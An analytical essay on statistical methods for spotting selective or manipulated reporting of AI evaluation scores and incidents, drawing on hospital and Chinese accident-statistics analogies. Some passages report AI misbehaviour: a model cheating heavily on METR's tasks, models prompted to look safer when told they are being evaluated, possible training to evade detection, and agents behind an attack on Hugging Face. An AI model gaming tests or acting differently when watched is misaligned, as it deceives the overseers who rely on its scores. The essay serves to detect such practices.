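Four of the nine scores lie within ten points below the limit and one lies within ten points above it. If scores near the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. An analyst might leave out the 54% score because it comes from an extra experiment. The split would then be four to none, with a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Two of those four scores come from the same model, and counting each model once leaves three on the favourable side and none on the other, with a p-value of 0.25. None of these results is close to significant, even though the ten-point window was chosen after the scores were known.

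The scores therefore give no statistical grounds for accusing xAI of anything. The company also published three results above its own limit and explained why the highest did not seriously concern it. That counts slightly in its favour, although we can't tell from published scores whether it left out others. If a company sets a limit on dishonesty and then trains its models to be more honest until they meet it, the limit has worked as intended.

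The scores can't prove that the models met the limit either. With 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a standard error of √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 52%, so Grok 4.1's long-run rate on questions like these could be above or below 50%.

The choice of setup affects the score far more than this random error does. Grok 4 Fast scored from 21% to 63%, depending on whether it reasoned before answering and whether it was instructed to be truthful. xAI's framework did not specify which setup the limit applied to. An outsider placing this model on a histogram would first have to decide which of its four scores to use.

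The benchmark has changed since then. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which uses the company's newer name, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and the company corrected the MASK result and several others five days later. By then the framework no longer had a MASK limit. Researchers could compare scores from before and after the limit's removal, as Kleven and Waseem did when Pakistan's tax reform removed the notches, but it would be very hard to attribute any difference to the limit because there are few scores on each side and the test has also changed.

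### Rounded scores, zeros and related models

On a hospital waiting list of 20,000 people, one patient changes the percentage by only 0.005 points. A MASK score can move in steps of 0.1 points, and most of xAI's cards round it to a whole percentage. A score of 49.7% would meet the limit, but rounding would make it 50%, which looks like a failure. Cybench, the hacking test, has only 40 tasks, so a single attempt at each gives steps of 2.5 points.

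Many safety scores are also zero or very close to it. Kaur considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the same number as in the widely used AdvBench set. If a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such prompts, the test will find no harmful answers about 59% of the time. When most models score exactly zero, the scores have no smooth density to estimate, and hardly any fall near a threshold at 5%.

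A score of zero can still be informative if the harm is not too rare. Kaur calculates that a test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to produce no harmful answers when the true rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%, so a score of zero barely helps to distinguish the two rates. For a more common harm, a score of zero on 458 prompts is enough to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a rate of 0.5% over 1%. These calculations assume that the prompts are roughly independent, which is optimistic if a test contains many variations on the same request.

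AI evaluation scores aren't independent of one another. Grok 4.1 with reasoning and Grok 4.1 without it are two ways of running the same model, and successive models from one company often share data, training methods and graders. Hospital data have a similar weakness because each trust appears every month, but the problem is worse in the AI data because there are only about a dozen developers.

An outsider can check some AI results by rerunning a public benchmark on a model that is still available, but can't repeat a past month in a hospital to check its records. Rerunning a benchmark works less well when the developer has modified it, as xAI did for Grok 4.20 without describing the changes in the model's card. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of that model to test, though it may behave differently from the final one.

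| Feature | Hospital waiting times | AI developers' reports | What the difference puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reporters | 128 to 139 trusts a year | 12 developers on METR's list | Having enough scores near the threshold |
| Frequency | Every month | Usually when a model is released | The assumption that a report's timing doesn't depend on the score |
| Definitions | National rules, with some room for judgement | Prompts, questions and scoring vary | The assumption that every score measures the same quantity |
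| Submission | Expected every month, with visible gaps | Mostly the developer's choice | The assumption that failing scores are not missing |
| Who sets the threshold | NHS England | Usually the developer, which can change or drop it | The assumption that the threshold doesn't depend on the scores |
| Type of variable | Almost continuous on a long waiting list | Often rounded, in large steps, or zero | The assumption of a continuous running variable |
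| Dependence | The same trusts report repeatedly | Few developers, with closely related models | The assumption of independent observations |
| Underlying records | Patient records, open to inspectors and some researchers | Mostly private transcripts, though outsiders can rerun public tests | Finding the cause of a jump |

### How many developers and years a test would need

Suppose all twelve developers adopted the same benchmark, setup and numerical threshold, and each published four scores a year. If a fifth of those 48 scores fell near the threshold, there would be 9.6 useful scores a year.

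If shaping put three quarters of the scores near the threshold on the favourable side, as in the earlier power calculations, an exact binomial test would need 30 independent ones for 80% power. The developers would take just over three years to produce that many. If milder shaping put only 60% on the favourable side, the test would need about 194, which would take 20 years.

Scores from the same developer are likely to be correlated, and correlated scores contain less information. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent scores is

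n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of scores near the threshold, m is the number from each developer, and ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same developer, here in which side of the threshold they fall on. If ρ is 0, every score counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the scores from one developer count as one. With twelve developers, the time needed to reach 30 effective scores depends heavily on ρ:

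| Correlation ρ | Scores needed near the threshold | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 84 | 8.75 |
| 0.4 or more | No number is enough | – |

The last row follows from the formula, because the effective number of scores approaches the number of developers divided by ρ as m grows. With twelve developers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 24, however long they keep reporting. Adding developers would help more than adding years. At the same correlation, 19 developers could produce 30 effective scores in five years.

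These figures are rough, because nobody knows the true correlation or how many scores would fall near a threshold that doesn't yet exist. They are also optimistic in one respect, because the binomial test needs a nearly flat density. McCrary's test allows for a slope but needs more data. If a fifth of the scores lay within five points of the threshold and the bandwidth was also five points, his formula implies that a total of about 830 scores would be needed for 80% power. At 48 scores a year, collecting them would take more than 17 years, even if every score were independent.

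### Pooling different thresholds

Researchers could collect data faster if they combined scores from different tests. They would measure each score's distance from its own threshold:

z = s(x − c) / w

Here x is the score, c is the threshold, and w is the unit of distance. The sign s is 1 if the developer benefits from a high score and −1 if it benefits from a low one. With w set to one percentage point, a dishonesty rate of 49% against a limit of 50% and a refusal rate of 91% against a minimum of 90% both give z = 1. The researchers would then test whether the density of z jumps at zero.

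The separate distributions can have different shapes. The pooled density is a weighted average of the separate ones, so if none of them jumps at its threshold, the pooled density doesn't jump at zero. Researchers have to correctly identify which side each developer prefers, since movements in opposite directions would partly cancel out. They also have to handle exact ties correctly, because a result with z = 0 can pass or fail. A dishonesty rate of exactly 50% fails a limit of "less than 1 in 2", while a refusal rate of exactly 90% passes a minimum of "at least 90%".

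Choosing w is harder. One percentage point is a small change on a test with 40 tasks and a fairly large one on a test with 1,000 questions. Dividing distances by the standard error puts them on a common scale for chance variation, which suits a search for developers that rerun a test until it passes but suits other kinds of shaping less well. Near a score of 50%, changing one verdict moves the result by about 0.3 standard errors on the 40-task test but only about 0.06 on the 1,000-question test. If staff changed the same number of verdicts on both tests, the shorter test's score would therefore move about five times as far on this scale.

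The most doubtful assumption is that developers set their thresholds without regard to their scores. Suppose twelve companies each test a model honestly and then set a limit three points beyond the result as a margin. Every company's z is 3, so the pooled histogram has twelve scores just above zero and none below it. That gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005, although nobody has altered a number. Hospital trusts could not produce this pattern by choosing their own limits, because they all faced the same 92% target. To rule out this explanation for AI developers, researchers would need dated evidence that each company fixed its threshold before it ran the test.

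## Finding selection and inconsistency in reported evaluation scores

A dozen developers publish too few scores for a density test. Other checks can work on one developer's report, and sometimes on a single number. They use simple arithmetic, or compare the reported results with the developer's earlier reports or with how other models answer the same questions.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer runs the same test N times on the same model and publishes only the highest score. If the runs are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the published score is on average

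μ + m × σ

where m depends only on N:

| Runs (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple (m) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The inflation from reporting only the best run grows slowly with the number of runs, so a reader who doesn't know that number can still put a rough limit on the inflation. The best of 100 runs is on average only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

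The reader needs the standard deviation across runs, though. Suppose a model taking a 200-question test always answers 120 questions correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 40, so its average score is 70%. Only the last 40 questions vary from run to run. The number of correct answers therefore has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.16 questions, or 1.58 percentage points, and the best of ten runs should score about 70 + 1.54 × 1.58 = 72.4%.

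A developer that reports a standard error will probably calculate it as √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), which is 3.24 points. This measures how much the score would vary across sets of 200 questions from the same source. Reruns of the same questions vary less, so a reader who multiplied 3.24 by 1.54 would estimate the inflation at 5 points, twice its real size. The 5-point estimate is right only if the developer draws new questions for every run. If the model gives identical answers every time, selecting among runs can't inflate the score.

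Readers can't detect selection from a published score alone. A system card would need to give the number of runs, their mean score and the standard deviation between them. With the mean, readers would no longer have to correct for selection.

### A dispute over a leaderboard

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish the score of only one. There is a well-documented dispute about this at Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into an Arena Score with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the usual scale,

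P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the version they chose. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

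The researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they ran an experiment with Cohere's own models. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well on Cohere's internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

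The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if the margins are for 95% intervals. The scores of two equal models would then differ by 12 points on average, and publishing only the higher one would inflate the reported score by an average of 0.56 × 11, or about 6 points.

The paper also simulates the effect of more versions, but its results are inconsistent. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Dividing these gains by the multiples in the table gives a standard deviation of 65 points for the first and 27 for the second, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

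The leaderboard's operators disputed the size of the effect. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and its results depended entirely on that choice. LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical models should be about 2.25 × 6 = 14 points too high. LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It had published its testing policy in March 2024 and said that any provider could submit as many versions as the system had room for.

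*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note apparently by the Arena's team, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. Suppose ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, and voting adds random error with a standard deviation of 6. The highest observed score will be on average 25 points above the group's mean, and only 3 or 4 of those points are luck. In the note's view, the other 21 are not a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model.

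LMArena seems right about the luck, but the selection could still be unfair. A company with 27 attempts can beat a company that has slightly better models but only one attempt. The version it chooses may also suit the people who vote on the site without being better elsewhere. In their first public response, LMArena's operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this missed the point, since the company can decide which model to release after seeing the scores.

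Private testing also gives companies more of the site's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

The inflation of a leaderboard score shrinks over time because people keep voting after the model's release, and these new votes have no selection bias. If 3,000 early votes have inflated a score by 11 points, adding 2,000 new ones reduces the inflation to about 6.6. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Scores in system cards are not corrected this way. Singh and colleagues would go further and require the publication of every score, including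 those of private versions.

### Choosing the scoring rule or the setup

A developer can get several scores from the same runs of a single model version. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) differed only in how METR scored attempts to cheat.

If METR had published only the first figure, readers could not have told from its 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours that the other two estimates lay outside that range, because the interval covers random error under one scoring rule. Readers would have placed the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. They wouldn't have known that this ranking depended on how METR treated cheating, or that METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent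 software.

The highest figure alone would have been more misleading. It corresponds to nearly seven working weeks, but METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The middle figure has a different weakness, because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so reporting only the 11.3-hour figure would not have meant picking a convenient rule. Setting a rule in advance prevents this kind of selection, but the rule can become a poor one when models change.

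The test setup can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

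| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above the highest score with the Standard harness. OpenAI used 99.9% in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much the setup matters. The two settings preserved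 GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its conversations.

Both of Astra's headline scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, to compare companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter, where it scored 99.9%, to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Readers who saw only the higher score would overestimate Astra's lead over other models, while those who saw only the lower one would underestimate what customers could do with it.

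For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score would usually be more relevant, because an attacker may have access to the same tools. If a score of 80% on such a test triggered expensive safeguards, a developer could truthfully report 62.7% and avoid them. Threshold-shopping means trying scoring rules, setups or thresholds until the result falls on the convenient side. Three scoring rules, two harnesses and six levels of effort give 36 possible results for one model. A reader can't tell how many the developer tried, but can list the choices a reasonable evaluator might have made and ask for the result under each. If all the results fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the developer needs to show that it chose its rule before running the test.

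Researchers in other fields look for a similar practice in published p-values, where the threshold is usually 0.05. A caliper test counts how many results fall just above and just below the threshold. The coin-toss calculation applies here too, so the test needs about 30 independent results near the threshold to detect even strong shaping reliably. If a tenth of all published results are that close, researchers need about 300 published results in total.

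A p-curve uses only the p-values below 0.05. If the studied effects don't exist and nobody has selected among analyses, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Real effects produce more small p-values. In studies with 80% power, about 89% of the significant p-values should be below 0.025. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept trying analyses until one gave a significant result. Five p-values are too few to establish such a pattern, and a system card may not contain any. Both methods are better suited to the large research literature on AI benchmarks than to one developer's reports.

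### Impossible percentages

Arithmetic can sometimes show that a single reported score is wrong. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced the best-known check, GRIM, which is short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If every answer is a whole number, the average of n answers must be a whole number divided by n. The same applies to percentages, as *GRIM*, a guide to the scrutiny software, explains.

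Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 71.0% of 198 questions correctly. Getting 140 right gives 70.7% and getting 141 right gives 71.2%, so no single run on all 198 questions can score 71.0%.

The score could be the average of five runs, since 703 correct answers out of 990 is 71.01%, or of two runs, since 281 out of 396 rounds to 71.0%. The developer might also have dropped five questions, since 137 out of 193 rounds to 71.0%. None of these practices is necessarily dishonest. The check shows only that the score and the description "one run on 198 questions" can't both be right, so the reader can ask the developer which is wrong.

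How many false scores the check catches depends on the number of questions and on rounding. A test with 198 questions has 199 possible scores, while there are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0 to 100.0, so a figure somebody made up at random would have about an 80% chance of being impossible. With 1,000 questions, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so the check catches nothing and is no use for most of xAI's MASK results. Averaging also weakens the check. Five runs of 198 questions allow 991 different totals, so almost any reported average will pass. Partial credit for some answers adds more possible scores.

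Brown and Heathers applied the check to psychology, where samples are often small. Of 260 recent articles in leading journals, 71 contained averages they could test. Thirty-six of those articles had at least one inconsistent average, and 16 had several. A typing error or an unreported missing answer can cause an inconsistency, so these figures don't measure fraud.

A report with several scores from the same data allows stronger checks. Fazekas and Kovács developed them for systems that sort cases into two classes, in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023). Consider a filter that should block dangerous requests. The numbers here come from an example in the description of the accompanying software, *mlscorecheck* (2023), though the filter is invented. There are 100 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and the developer reports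 three scores:

- The filter made the right decision for 84.64% of all requests (its accuracy).
- It blocked 81% of the dangerous requests (its sensitivity).
- Its F₁ score was 0.4894. This score combines sensitivity with the share of blocked requests that really were dangerous.

The sensitivity means that the filter blocked 81 dangerous requests and missed 19. The accuracy means that it was right 931 times out of 1,100, so it must have let through 850 harmless requests and wrongly blocked 150. The F₁ score then has to be

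2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 0.4894

and the report is consistent. If the developer had claimed an F₁ score of 0.5094, at least one of its numbers would have been wrong. In general, the test looks for a pair of whole numbers, the correct decisions in each class, that would produce all the reported scores after rounding. If no such pair exists, the scores can't have come from the test that the developer described. The method handles 20 common scores for a single test set, but only four when the developer has averaged results over several data sets or parts of one.

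Unlike density tests, these consistency checks can expose a problem in a single report, without relying on a p-value or assuming a smooth curve. But passing them is only weak evidence that a score was reported honestly. A score selected as the best of ten honest runs will pass, and so will an invented score if the person who made it up checked the arithmetic.

A software fault can also produce a score that is consistent but wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe two such faults in their own small study of two models and five benchmarks, neither of which could have been found from the reported numbers. One was in the program that extracted a model's answers, which could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as incorrect. They introduced the other while repairing an earlier fault, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw output.

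Developers also leave out many of the numbers that the checks require. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. It came from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Even this figure is ambiguous, because Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt. It counted prompts, so a reader can't recover the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

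### Patterns in individual answers

An auditor with access to a model's answers can go beyond the total score. A student who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones has an odd result, even if the final mark is average. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this idea to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They treated a safe answer as a correct one and estimated the probability of it as

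P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. These values were estimated from the models' answers.

A person-fit test then measures how unusual one model's answers are. Suppose a model of a given ability has chances of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of answering four questions safely. If it passes the two easy ones and fails the two hard ones, that pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.397. The reverse pattern has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0009, although the score is 50% either way. The test takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected for a model of that ability and divides by the standard deviation. The result is 0.9 for the normal pattern and −4.8 for the reverse one.

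To see what the test would catch, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This made the models look safer than they normally were. In some runs the instruction applied to every question, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the cutoff so that the test would flag 10% of ordinary models.

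| Questions affected | Flagged by person-fit test |
|---|---|
| Weakest category, or those with a trigger phrase | 80 to 100% |
| All questions, two simpler versions of the instruction | 18 to 20% |
| All questions, version with an incentive | 70% |

The person-fit test misses many uniform changes because a model that becomes more cautious on every question looks like an ordinary, more cautious model. An outsider can catch most of these changes by comparing the model with its own past. The researchers re-estimated ability from 40 questions, compared it with an earlier estimate, and caught 84% of the uniform changes. Using both tests caught 94 to 97% of all altered runs, whichever questions the instruction affected. Flagging a model when either test is positive produces at least as many false alarms as using the person-fit test alone.

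False alarms matter if few models are altered. Suppose 5 models in 100 have been altered to behave differently on selected questions. A test with a 10% false-positive rate that catches 90% of them will flag, on average, 4.5 altered models and 9.5 ordinary ones. About a third of the flags would be correct, so each one should lead to a closer look rather than an accusation.

The researchers changed the models' behaviour and did not test cases where staff alter the results. A developer that rewrote the verdicts in one embarrassing category would probably leave a similar pattern, but the test couldn't detect it from a system card because it needs the verdict on every question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that they used only instructions to change the models' behaviour, and that a model trained to evade the tests might be harder to catch.

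Their third method checks whether a company is still serving the same model by comparing the model's answers with answers collected earlier. It correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Singh and colleagues also point out that nothing guarantees customers get the version ranked on Chatbot Arena, and this method could help check that.

### When a test finds no failures

A result of zero leaves little to analyse, but a reader can calculate how bad the model might still be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

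p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a model that fails once in every 34 attempts. With no failures in 520 trials, the limit is 0.57%.

A test with no failures is much less convincing if the developer chose it from several tests. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 trials. If the developer runs five such tests with fresh prompts, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one with no failures to publish. Across all 500 trials, the model would fail five times on average.

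Similar prompts also weaken the evidence. If the 100 prompts come from ten templates and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 53, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 5.5%. Kaur regards using the effective sample size this way as only an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly. Kaur also found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' questions, so a limit on the failure rate for test prompts may not hold for ordinary use. The comparison did not include real attacks.

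### When silence is bad news

Sometimes developers leave out an entire result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should often assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Suppose every developer has a score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and readers know that every developer ran the test. If nobody published, readers would expect each score to be 50, so developers with more than 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then expect an average of 25 from the rest, so those with more than 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish.

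The argument requires that readers can trust a published score, that publishing costs nothing, and that every developer wants to appear to have a high score. It also requires readers to know that the developer has a result. If only half of developers ran the test and nobody can tell which, a silent one may simply have no score. Solving for the point at which a developer gains nothing by publishing gives

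t² + 2t − 1 = 0

where t is the score as a fraction of 100. The solution is 0.41, so developers with scores below 41 stay silent and readers should expect about 41 from a silent developer. That is only slightly worse than the average of 50. If 90% of developers ran the test, the figure falls to 24.

A missing result is therefore most suspicious when the developer has reported the same test before. For example, xAI clearly knew how to run the political bias test that it left out of some later cards, so this omission is more informative than if xAI had never used the test. Even so, xAI may have dropped the test because it no longer found it useful. Developers can have security reasons for withholding other results, such as details of what a model knows about weapons.

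Outside evaluations can also go unpublished. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. METR didn't change its conclusions in response to their review, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. When a developer has that power, the absence of a critical outside report is not a reliable sign that evaluators found no problems.

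A reader can list the tests in a developer's earlier system cards and its rivals' cards, then use correlations between benchmarks to estimate the missing scores. Among 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, so omitting one of them hides little. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. If a developer reports an excellent HarmBench score and omits OR-Bench-Hard, readers have reason to suspect that the model also refuses many harmless requests. A model one standard deviation above average on HarmBench would be expected to score about 0.7 standard deviations below average on OR-Bench-Hard, with a typical error of about 0.7 standard deviations.

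Where no such correlation is available, a reader can calculate the best and worst cases. If a developer reports an average of 90% on six of eight benchmarks, the average over all eight could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%.

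## Testing incident counts for under-reporting and reclassification

Unreported incidents are much harder to notice than missing benchmarks. A reader can notice a missing benchmark by comparing a developer's system cards, but outsiders have no list of the incidents that should have been reported. Economists faced the same problem with China's accident statistics, where officials' careers depended on how many deaths they reported.

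### China's death ceilings

In 2004 the Chinese government began to set yearly ceilings on accidental deaths in each province, both in total and for categories such as coal mining, road traffic and fires. An official whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose a promotion. For *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) collected reported deaths and ceilings for 2005 to 2012, mostly from the *People's Daily*, and divided the deaths by the ceilings. A ratio of 1 or less meant that the province had met its target. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gives the example of a province that makes sure to report 1,300 deaths but not 1,301.

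For all accidental deaths together, the data cover 31 provinces over eight years, or 248 province-years. McCrary's test finds a sharp drop in density just above 1, with an estimated jump of −2.72 and a test statistic of −4.23. If the jump is a difference in logarithms, as in McCrary's formula, the density just above the ceiling was about a fifteenth of the density just below it. Each province appears eight times, so the test statistic has the same weakness as the one for English hospital trusts. If each province's eight results were identical, the statistic would shrink to about −1.5, which isn't significant. But results do vary from year to year, and the seven narrower categories also all have significant jumps at 1.

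Real safety improvements alone are unlikely to produce such a sharp edge. The average province reported about 2,960 deaths a year. If deaths occur independently, chance moves that total by about √2,960, or 54 deaths (1.8%). Officials who relied on safer roads and mines would therefore sometimes exceed the ceiling they aimed for, which would blur the edge. Even if they waited until December to act, chance would move that month's deaths by about 16, or 0.5% of the year's total. Accidents that kill several people at once make the variation larger.

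Fisman and Wang ran the same test on deaths up to the end of September, looking for a jump at 75% of the yearly ceiling, and found a significant one only for coal mining (p = 0.028). They say they "reject" a jump in the other categories, but this kind of test can only fail to find one. The comparison still helps address an innocent explanation for the year-end drop. The government based each ceiling largely on the previous year's deaths, so a province with slowly falling deaths might finish just under its ceiling without trying. In that case, it should also have been just under three quarters of the ceiling in September. The comparison is imperfect because accidents aren't spread evenly over the year. Many provinces' coal deaths were already close to the full-year ceiling by September, and the jump at the ceiling itself was sharper.

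The timing also shows that officials responded late in the year, when they knew how many more deaths their limit allowed. It doesn't show whether they changed the records or closed dangerous mines until January.

The jump was smallest for fires and for severe workplace accidents (those that killed at least three people), which are harder to hide or relabel because neighbours and journalists notice them. This pattern supports the idea that officials manipulated the figures, since a late safety campaign would have no obvious reason to be least effective against the most visible accidents. But fires and severe accidents may also be harder to prevent on short notice, as Fisman and Wang acknowledge. Small death counts probably don't fully explain the pattern, because the average province reported 43 fire deaths and 54 deaths in severe accidents, but only 13 in agriculture, where the jump was larger.

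Officials had several ways to keep a death out of the count. A road death counted against the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days of the accident. Later deaths were classified as natural, which gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week. Road deaths made up nearly 80% of the total, so this rule could affect most of the data. Officials also had some discretion in classifying workplace deaths. In 2007 the safety regulator had to clarify that a death at an unlicensed company was still a workplace death, but its note had no legal force.

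Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, and Fisman and Wang say they can't exclude a real improvement in safety. Provinces may have prevented many deaths and then adjusted the count for the last few. Some provinces made local officials' promotions depend on staying within local ceilings. This reduced the chance that a province would exceed its ceiling by about ten percentage points, from 19%, although the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. With their own careers at stake, local officials may have worked harder on safety, and they may also have become more willing to help their superiors keep the reported number down.

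The jump also doesn't measure how many deaths went unreported in total. The official figures for 2005 imply a workplace death rate of 1.8 per 100,000 people, almost the same as the American rate. Fisman says in the interview that a Chinese worker's risk of dying was more than ten times an American's, so the official count may have been far too low everywhere. Because the government set its ceilings from the reported figures, uniform under-reporting would leave the ratios unchanged, so a density test can't detect it here either.

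### Rate, exposure and reporting

The number of reports an analyst should expect is

expected reports = λ × T × q

where λ is the incident rate, T is the exposure (the amount of activity in which incidents could occur) and q is the probability that an incident ends up in a report. These three invented developers would each report about ten incidents:

| Developer | Incidents per million agent runs (λ) | Million runs (T) | Probability of reporting (q) | Expected reports |
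|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 100% | 10 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 10% | 10 |

Developer C's model is ten times as dangerous as A's, but their counts look the same. More years of data won't help if nothing else changes. Suppose that incidents occur independently at a steady rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If each incident has the same chance q of being reported, the reports also follow a Poisson distribution, and

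P(k reports) = e^(−λTq) × (λTq)^k / k!

λ, q and T appear only as a product. If the developer publishes its exposure T, an analyst can divide the count by T to estimate λq, but every pair of λ and q with the same product fits the data equally well.

The probability that an event is reported, q, is the product of the chances of detecting it, classifying it as an incident and submitting the report. If these are 60%, 50% and 90%, q is 27%. Strategic reporting usually involves only the last two steps, though a company can also avoid detecting incidents by not looking for them.

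A change in any of these steps can make reported incidents rise while actual incidents fall, or the reverse. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in a million runs and reports a quarter of them, or 10. The next year it halves its incident rate to 20 in a million runs, but it also installs a much better monitor and reports three quarters of them, or 15. Ranking developers by reported incidents would penalize this one for improving its monitor.

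### Comparison categories, severity ratios and zeros

Separating λ from q requires something that affects one without affecting the other. Fisman and Wang's comparison with fires and severe accidents uses this principle. For an AI developer, the incidents that are hard to hide could be break-ins at other companies, since the victim may disclose them first. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack on its systems on 16 July, and that OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. A developer can more easily keep quiet about an agent that deletes files on an internal server.

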